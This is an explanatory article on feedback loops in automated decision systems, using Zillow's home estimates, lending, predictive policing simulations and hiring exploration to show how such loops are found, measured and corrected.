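# Finding, measuring and limiting feedback loops in automated decision systems

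## What a feedback loop is and how to find one in a decision system

A feedback loop exists when a system's output changes the inputs it later receives. Many automated decision systems are part of one. A bank uses software to predict who will repay, lends accordingly, and then uses the repayments as data for the next version of the software. A video site bases its recommendations on what people have watched, which its earlier recommendations influenced. Such a loop can enlarge an early mistake, let it fade, or correct it. An operator usually can't determine which of these is happening from the system's accuracy figures alone.

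House prices are an unusually well-measured example of a feedback loop. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimate of market value, the Zestimate, for 116 million homes. Owners consult the estimate when they set an asking price. Zillow then uses the asking price to revise the estimate and shows buyers the new figure. After the sale, the sale price feeds into the estimates of similar homes, whose owners may be about to sell too.

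Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured how Zillow's estimates of home values affect asking and sale prices. They followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from March 2019 to March 2021, collecting each home's page roughly every two weeks. A good house raises both the estimate and the price, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that estimates affect prices. The researchers therefore used three dates in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and estimates jumped for reasons unrelated to the homes. An estimate 1% higher before listing led to an asking price 0.733% higher. With the asking price held fixed, an estimate 1% higher during the sale led to a sale price 0.081% higher.

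Both numbers are below one, so an error shrinks at each link. When Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparable homes with these strengths and raised the estimates by 20% on average, prices jumped and then returned to their old level after about 60 simulated weeks. Averaging also helped, because the software draws on many comparable homes and a mistake about one house is offset by opposite mistakes about others. Real prices behaved similarly. The COVID-19 emergency declaration of March 2020 pushed prices up in some postcodes and down in others, beyond what the homes and areas would explain, and the gaps closed within a few months.

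### The basic terms

A decision system turns information about a case into a decision. It includes software and the people and rules that act on the software's output. Its information environment is the records, documents, behaviour and beliefs it draws its inputs from. Zillow's includes listings, tax records and past sales. It also includes what owners believe their homes are worth, because owners base their asking prices on that belief.

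An amplifying loop enlarges a deviation on each trip round the loop, and a damping loop shrinks it. In the simplest case, the type of loop depends on its gain, *g*, which is the product of the strengths of all the links along the path. A deviation of size *e* becomes *g* × *e* after one trip and *gⁿ* × *e* after *n* trips. If estimates depended on asking prices alone, with a gain of 0.733, a 20% error would shrink to 14.7%, then 10.7%, and would drop below 1% on the tenth trip. With a gain of 1.1, the same error would pass 50% on the tenth trip.

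A damped loop can still have a large error. If a fault adds a new error *b* on every trip around the loop, the total error settles at *b* / (1 − *g*), where *g* is the gain. With a gain of 0.733, a fault that adds 2% per trip produces a standing error of about 7.5%.

Many writers call feedback loops "positive" when they amplify changes and "negative" when they damp them, while others use the words to mean welcome and unwelcome. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out this confusion in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* and prefer to ask whether a system settles down, and in what state. A loop can amplify small deviations and still settle down, for instance when it reaches a ceiling.

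Narrowing is a decline over time in the variety of options, sources or answers that a system or its users consider. It can happen even when every individual prediction is correct. For example, a news site may keep recommending one kind of article that its readers like until they see no other kind.

An independent signal is evidence about the world that the system's earlier outputs did not shape. For example, a home seller gets one by noticing that nobody comes to view the house. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change or some of its inputs are wrong. In a feedback loop, it depends largely on independent signals, because they help correct mistaken estimates.

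### Why measured accuracy can stay high

Operators usually judge a prediction by comparing it with the outcome. In a feedback loop, the prediction may have helped cause that outcome, in which case the comparison makes the system look better than it is.

In July 2025, Zillow reported that its home price estimates, called Zestimates, had a median error of 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for all others. The estimate for a listed home uses the asking price. Zillow also keeps a hidden estimate that ignores the listing, according to a press report quoted in Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow’s price estimates are* (2024). In Austin, a little over 94% of homes sold within 10% of the last displayed estimate, compared with about 66% for the hidden one. Much of that gap comes from real information in the asking price, since an owner knows about a new kitchen that the tax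 record doesn't show. But the asking price also partly repeats the earlier estimate, and the sale price, against which accuracy is measured, follows the asking price closely. Nobody can tell from the gap how much of the accuracy comes from owners' knowledge and how much from the estimate's influence on prices. Even the hidden estimate relies on sales of comparable homes whose buyers and sellers had seen Zestimates.

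*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) models mathematically where this could end. In the model, the software displays a confidence level calculated from the gap between its estimates and sale prices. Sellers rely more on an estimate when the displayed confidence is high. Sale prices therefore move closer to the estimates, the measured gap shrinks, and the displayed confidence rises again. If nothing interrupts the process, estimates and sale prices coincide, displayed confidence reaches its maximum, and prices bear no relation to what buyers would have paid without the software.

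The actual market is far from that point. Malik and Manzoor found that a $10,000 rise in the estimate raised the expected sale price by about $1,500, and that this reliance varied with the width of the displayed price range, as their argument requires. Fu and colleagues reached their less worrying conclusion with a simulation that holds the strength of every response constant. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people rely more on a system as its reported accuracy improves. An operator can check this by measuring how much people's decisions change when the output changes, and comparing that figure across software releases.

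*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes medical prediction models that harm a group of patients after deployment and yet keep good discrimination, which is the ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. Suppose that 40 out of 100 patients would die with intensive treatment and 70 without it. A model puts their risk at 70%, doctors withhold the treatment as futile, and 70 die. An audit that compares predictions with deaths would find the forecast exact and miss the 30 avoidable deaths. The paper also proves that if a model's predicted risks match observed frequencies both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment.

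A useful system can also look inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the outcome being forecast. It gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon return. Staff follow up with the high-risk patients, many of whom then stay well, so the forecasts appear wrong. A model retrained on those good results will underestimate the risk of a patient who gets no follow-up.

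Static statistics cannot distinguish these situations. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) notes that situations that call for quite different judgements about fairness can produce identical figures for inputs, predictions and outcomes. To tell them apart, the operator needs to know which step causes which.

### The steps of a decision, and five places where a loop can close

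Pagan and colleagues lay out a decision system as a chain, which a lender illustrates well:

1. Sampling: out of the whole population, a particular person applies for a loan.
2. Characteristics: the person has a real ability to repay, written *θ*, which nobody can observe directly.
3. Features: the lender measures stand-ins for it, *x*, such as a credit score.
4. Outcome: in time the loan is repaid or not, written *y*, which is again an imperfect sign of *θ*.
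5. Model: from past pairs of features and outcomes, a training process produces a formula that turns *x* into a prediction, *ŷ*.
6. Decision: a rule turns the prediction into an action, *d*, in the simplest case by approving everyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds a threshold.

The outcome becomes known only after the decision, and the new pair of *x* and *y* may then be added to the data for the next model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes most decision systems, from job screening to insurance pricing, as having much the same structure. A feedback loop forms when the decision changes one of the earlier steps, and Pagan and colleagues name five types after the step affected. To show how each type behaves, they simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. In most runs, group 1 was more interested in the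 item.

In a sampling loop, a system's decisions change who uses it next. For example, speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers drives them away, the remaining recordings come from native speakers, and the next model works even worse for non-native speakers. In the simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. Group 2 fell from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and remained there. The size of that fall depends on the assumed rule for newcomers, but it illustrates how a system can end up with a narrower range of users while those who remain are content.

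The individual loop changes the person's real characteristics. A news recommender that keeps offering one view of a political question may shift the reader's opinion towards it. In a simulation, users who began with a mild interest in an item ended with a strong one, and those who began slightly uninterested lost interest altogether. The data described these users correctly throughout, as their interests changed.

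In an outcome loop, the system's decision changes the outcome before anyone records it. A lender who expects a borrower to default charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Pagan and colleagues assumed that recommending an item raises the chance of a click by 20% and that not recommending it lowers the chance by 20%. After about 10,000 steps, their model predicted clicks well, but its estimates of users' real interest were off by around 0.2 in each direction on a scale from 0 to 1. A test of accuracy on clicks would have missed this error.

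In the ML (machine learning) model loop, the decision determines which cases enter the training or test data. An employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them, and a predictive policing system records crime only where officers patrol. The simulated model quickly became accurate for group 1, whose members received most of the recommendations, but stayed inaccurate for group 2 much longer. It eventually improved for group 2 because random noise occasionally led it to recommend the item to someone in that group. This was an accidental form of exploration, which usually means deliberately making some decisions the model would not choose, to learn what happens.

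The remaining type, the feature loop, changes what the system measures about a person without necessarily changing the person. For example, a credit score rises when someone repays a loan and falls when they default. In the simulation, the two groups had the same average interest, but the initial data understated group 2's by 0.2. Each recommendation added new, accurate information about what the user liked, and after 50,000 steps the understatement had almost disappeared.

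This correction worked because the returning record carried an independent signal, the user's own behaviour. The outcome is different when the system's own verdict comes back as evidence. The British Home Office once used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk. According to the BBC, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove argued that refusal rates helped to decide which countries went on a list of suspect nationalities. They said the tool flagged applicants from those countries and flagged applications failed more often, which reinforced the list. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) sets out the legal complaint that refusals counted as adverse events, so a nationality could stay on the list because it was already there. The Home Office dropped the tool before a court tested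 the argument, so this remains the campaigners' account. Both cases are feature loops, but the practical difference for a reviewer is whether the person or the system wrote the record that returns.

Pagan and colleagues checked their five types against 24 research papers and could classify every example, though they expect others to refine the list. They also distinguish adversarial loops, in which people respond strategically to the decision rule. For example, applicants who open several credit lines to look more creditworthy change their features but not their ability to repay.

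### Loops between systems, and loops at different speeds

The five types describe one decision-maker and one chain. Loops can also run between separate systems that use each other's output, and a diagram of either system alone will not show them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, calls these hidden feedback loops. It gives the example of a web page on which one system picks products and another picks reviews. Changing the products changes which reviews people click, the review system adapts, and clicks on the products shift in turn. Two investment firms that have never dealt with each other can also be linked this way, because a bug in one firm's forecasting model can move share prices that the other's model uses.

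Sculley and colleagues trace many such loops to undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's predictions without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. An engineer on a deadline may use whichever prediction is easiest to get, perhaps from a log file, creating a new path for feedback. Generated text spreads in a similar way. A search-based assistant (a language model that retrieves documents and answers from them) may retrieve a page that it or another model wrote.

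A loop's speed matters just as much for detection. The fastest loops close at the next query, without any retraining, because the system looks up a record that its last output changed, such as a list or a credit file. Slower loops close at the next retraining, and the slowest at the next round of data collection, such as a new intake of applicants or a yearly survey. One system can contain loops of different speeds. Zillow refreshes its estimates several times a week, so an asking price feeds back into them within days. Sale prices take far longer, because homes that sold in Fu and colleagues' data took an average of 74 days from listing to closing in Boston and 72 in Pittsburgh. A four-week trial of a new estimate would therefore show how asking prices respond but miss most of the sales.

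A decision can also have an effect some time before that effect feeds back into the system. A higher interest rate changes a borrower's chance of default at once, but the default reaches the model only when someone retrains it. Sculley and colleagues warn that loops are harder to detect and address when they develop gradually because the model is updated infrequently. Seeing no sign of a loop in the first quarter after launch is therefore weak evidence that a system has none.

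### A procedure for tracing loops

An operator can find most loops with pen and paper, by putting four tasks to each part of the system in turn.

1. **List every output.** The headline score is only one. Rankings, displayed confidence ranges, default settings and log files belong on the list, and so do refusals and cases that the system passed over.
2. **Ask who or what acts on it.** Include staff, other software, and the people whom the system judges. Access logs reveal consumers that nobody declared, and access restrictions stop new ones from appearing unnoticed.
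3. **Ask which record that action changes.** Name the actual table and field. Count a record that never comes into being, such as the repayment history of a refused applicant, as a change.
4. **Ask whether the system reads that record.** It may do so when it makes a decision, when someone retrains it, or when someone tests it. Data bought from outside needs the same question, because a supplier may have derived it from the changed record.

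If the answer at the last step is "yes", the system has a feedback loop. For each loop, the operator should record how long one pass around it takes, whether it pushes the output further in the same direction or back, and which independent signal, if any, enters along the path.

How far to follow a path is a matter of judgement, and it helps to know roughly how strong each link is. Malik and Manzoor found that a sale price $10,000 higher raised the estimates of about 25 similar homes by $2,000 or more each. Combined with their figure for reliance, this means that a $10,000 overestimate for one home would add $1,500 to its sale price and about $300 to each similar home's estimate. That is only 3% of the original error per home, but it adds up to about $7,500 across 25 homes, so a path with many branches deserves attention even when each branch is weak.

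A poor trace often lists only one output, or names only the user in the original specification. To check for missing paths, the operator can work backwards from 50 recent rows of training data, asking whether each field's value could have been different if the system had decided differently. If it could, and the field is not in the trace, the trace has probably missed a path. To test whether a suspected link is real, the operator can use the method of Fu and colleagues, which looks at the dates of past software releases. If the output jumped on a release date for purely technical reasons and people's decisions jumped after it, the link exists, and the ratio of the two jumps estimates its strength.

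### Worked example: a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk

An invented lender offers three-year loans of $10,000. It charges 8% interest to applicants with a predicted default risk below 7%, charges 16% to those between 7% and 15%, and refuses the rest. Pagan and colleagues note that all five of their types of feedback loop can occur together in lending, and all five appear in the trace of this lender, along with a path through another firm.

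| Output | What follows | Record that changes | When the system reads it | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rate | Larger payments cause some extra defaults | Repayment history | Next retraining | Outcome |
| Higher rate | A credit agency receives news of paid and missed instalments | Credit score | Borrower's next application | Feature |
| Refusal | No loan, so no repayment to observe | Training data, which lack the case | Next retraining | ML model |
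| Higher rate | Applicants with cheaper offers go elsewhere | Pool of borrowers | Next intake and retraining | Sampling |
| Higher rate | Payments use up the borrower's savings | Bank statements | Borrower's next application | Individual |
| Higher rate | After a missed payment, a second lender raises its own price and the borrower falls behind there too | Shared credit file | Borrower's next application | Between systems |

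The outcome loop can hide a model's error. Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 6% would default at the cheaper rate. The first model wrongly scores them at 9%, so they pay 16% interest and their monthly instalment is $352 instead of $313. Suppose the extra $39 raises defaults to 8%. The lender compares the 9% forecast with the 8% result and reports an error of one percentage point. After retraining, the model predicts 8%, the applicants stay in the expensive band, 8% default again, and the reported error is zero. Measured against the 6% who would default at the cheaper rate, the error starts at three points and settles at two instead of growing, which means 20 avoidable defaults in every 1,000 loans. If the first model had scored the same people at 6.5%, they would have paid the lower rate and defaulted at 6%, and that forecast would have looked almost as accurate.

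Through the feature loop, the 920 borrowers who repay at the high rate get better credit scores, which may put some of them below the 7% line when they next apply. The 80 who default get lower scores, including the 20 who would have managed the smaller instalment. The lender learns nothing about applicants above 15%, so an overestimate of their risk can go uncorrected indefinitely.

The lender can't tell from its ordinary records how often borrowers in the middle band would default at 8% interest. It can find out by giving that rate to a large enough random share of the band. A hundred such loans would produce about six defaults, compared with eight at the higher rate, and that difference could easily be due to chance. To distinguish a 6% default rate from an 8% default rate at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the lender needs roughly 2,500 borrowers at each interest rate.

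## Correcting records that exist only where the system looked

The lender in the last example has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. Police patrols and job interviews leave similar gaps, and collecting more data in the same way does not fill them. To correct for them, the operator needs to know how likely the system was to choose each place or person, and must keep that probability above zero.

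### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models policing with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. The officer finds a crime with probability *a* in A or *b* in B, and each crime found adds a ball of that area's colour. An area with 60% of the recorded crime therefore gets 60% of the patrols. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of actual crime.

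The software goes wrong even under the model's favorable assumptions that the officer has no prejudices and finds crime at exactly the true rate.

Suppose that both areas have the same crime rate. If red balls make up a share *x* of the urn, the next new ball is red with probability *x*, so the expected share tomorrow equals the share today, and nothing pulls it towards the correct 50%. Each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills, so the effects of early luck persist. The long-run share follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely. Starting with more balls in the same proportions makes the final share more predictable but doesn't bring its expected value closer to 50%. With 609 red and 379 black, the numbers of recorded incidents in two Oakland districts, the final share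 has a 95% chance of landing within about three percentage points of 61.6%.

If the crime rates differ, the probability that the next new ball is red becomes

*xa* / (*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*)

If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, A's correct share is 10/21, or 47.6%. The formula gives this share at *x* = 50%, but once the share has fallen to 47.6%, the formula gives 45.2%, and the share keeps falling. Officers visit A less often and also find slightly less per visit, and both effects are recorded in the urn as a lack of crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to B.

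The runaway can take a very long time. In this model, the number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power *a*/*b*. Starting from 100 of each, area A's share of patrols would typically take about 307,000 finds to drop from half to a third. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would take about 400. A department with nearly equal areas and a long memory should therefore worry more about errors in its starting data than about a runaway. Software that discards old records shifts patrols faster, because recent finds make up more of its data.

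### What reports from residents add

Residents call the police from both areas, wherever the officer happens to be. If patrols do not affect how often people call, these reports are an independent signal. Let *w* be the weight of reports in the data and 1 − *w* the weight of officers' finds. Each day, area A gains *wa* from reports, plus (1 − *w*)*a* if the officer was there. The share stops moving when A's part of the new records equals its part of the old ones:

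*x* = [*x*(1 − *w*)*a* + *wa*] / [*x*(1 − *w*)*a* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *w*)*b* + *w*(*a* + *b*)]

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation. Its stable solution, or fixed point, is

*x*\* = (1 + *k*)/2 − √[((1 + *k*)/2)² − *ks*]

where *s* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) is A's correct share and *k* = *w*(*a* + *b*) / [(1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*)] compares the volume of reports with the difference in finds. For rates of 10% and 11% and *w* = 0.5, *k* is 21 and the fixed point is 11 − √111, or 46.4%.

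| Weight of residents' reports | Area A's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 1 (reports only) | 47.6% (correct) |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.01 | 9.0% |
| 0 (finds only) | 0% |

Even a few reports prevent the complete collapse, but the loop still settles at a wrong value. At a weight of one tenth, area A's share of patrols is ten percentage points lower than it should be. In practice, the weight depends largely on the type of crime. Victims report most of the burglaries that police know about, whereas police detect drug offences mainly through their own activity.

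Crime reports can also be biased, because reporting rates can differ between areas. If two areas have equal crime but residents report 40% of it in one and 60% in the other, the first area accounts for only 40% of the reports. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported less received fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of their actual crime. A department can check for differences in reporting by surveying residents about crimes they suffered, including those they never reported.

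### Discarding finds in proportion to patrols

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose drawing another ball from the urn after each find and adding the new record only if the two colours differ. A find in an area that receives 90% of the patrols therefore has a 10% chance of entering the data, and a find in the other area has a 90% chance.

Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B. They find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, so A appears to have nine times as much crime in the raw record. The filter keeps a tenth of the crimes found in A and nine tenths of those found in B, which leaves nine from each area.

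The same cancellation works for any rates. The chance that a day adds a red ball is *x* (the officer goes to A) times *a* (finds a crime) times 1 − *x* (the record survives the filter). For a black ball it is (1 − *x*) × *b* × *x*. Both products contain *x*(1 − *x*), so red and black balls are added in the ratio *a* to *b* regardless of where patrols have gone. With rates of 10% and 11%, red balls make up 47.6% of those added, and the urn converges on that share from any starting point. If residents of both areas report crime equally readily, their reports already come in this ratio, so the filter should apply only to crimes that officers find.

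The drawback is that only 18 of the 100 finds in the example are kept. An operator can instead keep every find and count each one as 1 divided by the probability that its area was visited, a survey method known as Horvitz–Thompson estimation. The 90 finds in A become 90/0.9 = 100, and the 10 in B become 10/0.1 = 100. Recommender systems weight clicks in much the same way. However, a single find in a rarely visited area gets a large weight, which makes the estimates unstable. A practical compromise is to set a minimum patrol probability for every area, which limits the largest weight.

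Both methods fail if an area has no chance of being visited. A department that always patrols the 20 highest-ranked squares on a map has no patrol finds from the other squares to reweight. Before using either method, it would have to choose some patrols at random, record the probabilities and log where officers actually went.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter with three Oakland districts whose police records held 609, 379 and 7 drug incidents. Estimates of actual drug use were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. They simulated 1,000 days with the first district paired with each of the others. Without the filter, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the first district in both pairings. With the filter, that district's share approached the correct values, 56.7% against the second district and 61.0% against the third. If reports had half the weight and there were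 no filter, the fixed-point formula would give 59.9% and 65.9%.

They also tried the filter on PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime with a model of earthquake aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate for each map square at time *t* as μ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)), where μ is a constant background rate and each past crime, at time *tᵢ*, adds a jump of size θω that fades at rate ω. The filter changes only the input records, so a department could use it without access to the program's code. Over 300 simulated year-long runs, PredPol's unfiltered predictions varied widely from run to run. The filtered predictions remained noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

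An operator can check for this problem by comparing how many crimes officers find per patrol hour in each area. These rates should differ if crime does. If they are similar but the predictions are very different, the predictions probably reflect past patrols. Another warning sign is an area whose share of the crimes officers find keeps growing while its share of residents' calls stays flat.

### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

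The best-known early study of this loop is a simulation, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). It combined a synthetic population of Oakland with a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, though estimated drug use was about equal between the two groups.

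That widely repeated result comes from uneven records entering the model once, without feedback. Lum and Isaac studied feedback in a separate run. They assumed that each targeted patrol would raise the number of crimes observed where it went by 20%, and they fed the extra crimes back into the model. The algorithm then predicted with steadily higher probability that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted. This shows how the software would respond to extra recorded crimes, but the 20% increase was an assumption and no city had used these predictions.

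Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that it used crime reports instead of arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest. Lum had chosen drug crime because health surveys provided an independent measure of it, and argued that any records with uneven coverage would cause the same problem. The urn model supports this general point, but also implies that the problem is much smaller for crimes that victims usually report.

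Semsar and colleagues studied a more realistic setting, with many neighbourhoods and changing crime. They simulated 300 days of Baltimore patrols, starting in January 2019, using the city's crime records. They compared PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, which sends officers to places where recorded crimes have clustered. One version used a month of records and the other at least a year. They tested each method in eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether the data included residents' reports. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime, two had a 75% chance, and so on.

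Police became more unevenly spread between neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month version of hot spots policing, and in three under the longer version. Under PredPol, the gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods widened in four settings and narrowed in four. Where it narrowed, patrols had started out heavier in one group's neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other's, so the gap might have reopened in the opposite direction over a longer run.

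Semsar and colleagues attribute this rise and fall in measured bias to shifts in the pattern of crime. When reports start to arrive from a new area, patrols move towards it and the measured bias falls for a while, but it can grow again as officers concentrate there. The direction of the bias also varied with the crime data used. PredPol's predictions shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered aggravated assaults, and towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it covered all crimes.

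PredPol was nevertheless the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and in six it had the smallest average gap in police per crime between Black and white neighbourhoods. An agency that replaced it with hot spots maps would still have had a feedback loop. The study treats the city's database as a complete list of crimes and assumes that patrols do not deter crime, so it is better evidence about how the methods differ than about what happened in Baltimore.

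### The randomised trial in Los Angeles

Field evidence is much scarcer. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, selected at random, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

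The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when analysts chose the boxes and days when the algorithm did. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people accounted for 66% of arrests on the analysts' days and 67% on the algorithm's. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Inside the boxes, arrests were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, at 326 across the three divisions compared with 169, after an adjustment for unequal numbers of days. The algorithm's boxes also contained far more reported crime. Arrests per crime were similar on both sets of days in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

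These results are evidence against a large, immediate effect on who gets arrested. They are weaker evidence about arrests inside the boxes, because there were few of them. In Southwest's boxes, the Black share of arrests was 70% on days when analysts chose the boxes and 76% on days when the algorithm did. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower on the algorithm's days to 17 points higher, so the trial could have missed a substantial shift.

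The trial was even less suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm learned from crime reports, so the doubled arrests did not directly enter its data, as they would have if a department had trained the same software on arrests. The trial also alternated between the algorithm and the analysts within the same divisions, so any gradual change in the crime records would have affected both, and a comparison between days would not have shown it. To detect such a change, a trial would have to assign whole areas to one method for many months and keep their records separate.

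The comparison was also with analysts' maps, so it could not reveal a bias that both methods shared. It counted only arrests, not stops and searches that ended without one. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this last limit and warn that their finding may not hold for software that uses arrests or personal information. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the 2015 report on the trial's effect on crime. Several of that report's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review of the field.

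Data on actual deployments could fill some of these gaps, but departments rarely keep the patrol logs needed to measure the link between a prediction and a new record. Journalists obtained real PredPol predictions for The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), but could not establish whether officers had gone to the predicted places or made arrests because of the predictions.

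### Where police use such software now

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and its maker changed its name to Geolitica. SoundThinking has since taken over Geolitica's customers and now sells prediction as part of a larger package. R Street Institute describes a general shift from stand-alone forecasting products to prediction within broader data systems. The police in Worcester, Massachusetts, for example, use SoundThinking's ResourceRouter, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department*. Spitler (2026) notes in *Fighting Pre-Crime?* that Palantir, a data analysis company, has marketed its Gotham platform to police as able to pinpoint likely crime locations.

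The same problem is more serious when software selects people. Chicago's "heat list", which the city abandoned in 2019, scored residents partly on their arrests. An evaluation by the research organisation RAND found that people on its first version were more likely to be arrested and no less likely to be shot. If being listed caused some of those arrests, the list helped to produce the data used to score people. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page quoted a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. A system that learned from such stops would have records of contraband only from the cars it had selected. Stopping a small random sample of drivers for comparison would raise obvious legal and ethical objections, so correction is much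 harder than with patrol routes.

### Selective labels in lending and hiring

Statisticians call the lender's version of this problem selective labels. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as repayment, and the lender has labels only for people it approved. This is the ML model loop described in the previous section. The error does not necessarily grow, since a mistaken prediction about a refused group can simply persist.

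Two common shortcuts make the problem worse. The first trains the model to imitate past decisions, which gives every applicant a label but also trains the model to repeat the decision-makers' errors. The second counts everyone who was refused as a failure. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) avoids both because both shortcuts treat a recruiter's decision as a measure of whether that decision was good.

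The data cover 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis at a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone and hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. The researchers trained a conventional model on interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired if interviewed. They then simulated its choices for 2018 and early 2019, adding new outcomes to its training data after every 100 applicants.

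They compared this with a model that also explores. Its score for each applicant is

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. For example, an applicant with a predicted chance of 15% and an uncertainty of 5 points scores 24.8, which is higher than the 23.9 for someone with a predicted chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 points. As interviews with similar people accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks, and so does the bonus it adds to the score. If the unfamiliar applicants turn out to be weaker, the model stops favouring them.

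| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models selected people who were far more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, but the exploring model selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the conventional model selected fewer. Much of that reduction was therefore unnecessary for finding good candidates. Li and colleagues also found that an exploring model with no access to race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

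The hiring rates are estimates, because many of the people whom the models chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues estimated their outcomes by reweighting those of similar applicants who were interviewed, much as a police department can reweight its finds. This works only if recruiters had no useful information that the data lacked. That assumption could be tested because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If strict recruiters had been spotting weaknesses that the data missed, their interviewees should have done better than those of lenient recruiters, but they did not.

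The study is a simulation on past records. The models could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, so the study does not show how a live system would develop. Hiring decisions are also the company's own judgements, which may be biased, and the researchers had performance ratings for only a few employees.

An organisation that assigns cases at random can explore with little extra effort, because its decision-makers differ. Lenient loan officers approve people whom strict ones would refuse, and those loans show how borderline applicants repay. To learn about people whom every officer would refuse, the organisation has to deliberately approve some of them.

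### Setting up exploration, and who pays for it

Suppose the invented lender from the previous section would normally refuse 2,000 applicants a quarter, whose predicted risk of default averages 22%. It approves one in ten of them at random, making 200 loans. If the model is right, about 44 borrowers will default. If their true risk is 12%, about 24 will, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. When the lender retrains its model, it gives each of the 200 records a weight of ten, because each stands for ten applicants, while ordinary approvals keep a weight of one.

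The lender could also vary the probability, approving one in five applicants just above its cut-off and one in 20 of the riskiest, with weights of 5 and 20. This costs less and concentrates the data on applicants for whom a better estimate might change the decision. But the riskiest group will have few loans, each with a heavy weight, so estimates for that group will be poor. Staff can ruin either design by cancelling random approvals that look bad to them. The lender should compare the number of applicants drawn with the number who received money, and investigate any shortfall.

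The burden of exploring falls on different people in each field. In Li and colleagues' hiring study, the exploring model produced an estimated 27 hires per 100 interviews, compared with 32 for the conventional model, so the company would lose up to five hires for every 100 interviews. That loss is uncertain, because among applicants who were actually interviewed, those whom only the exploring model ranked in the top half were hired slightly more often (10.7%) than those whom only the conventional model ranked there (8.2%). Some applicants also lose interviews, because the number of interviews is fixed. The Asian share of interviewees fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the exploring model.

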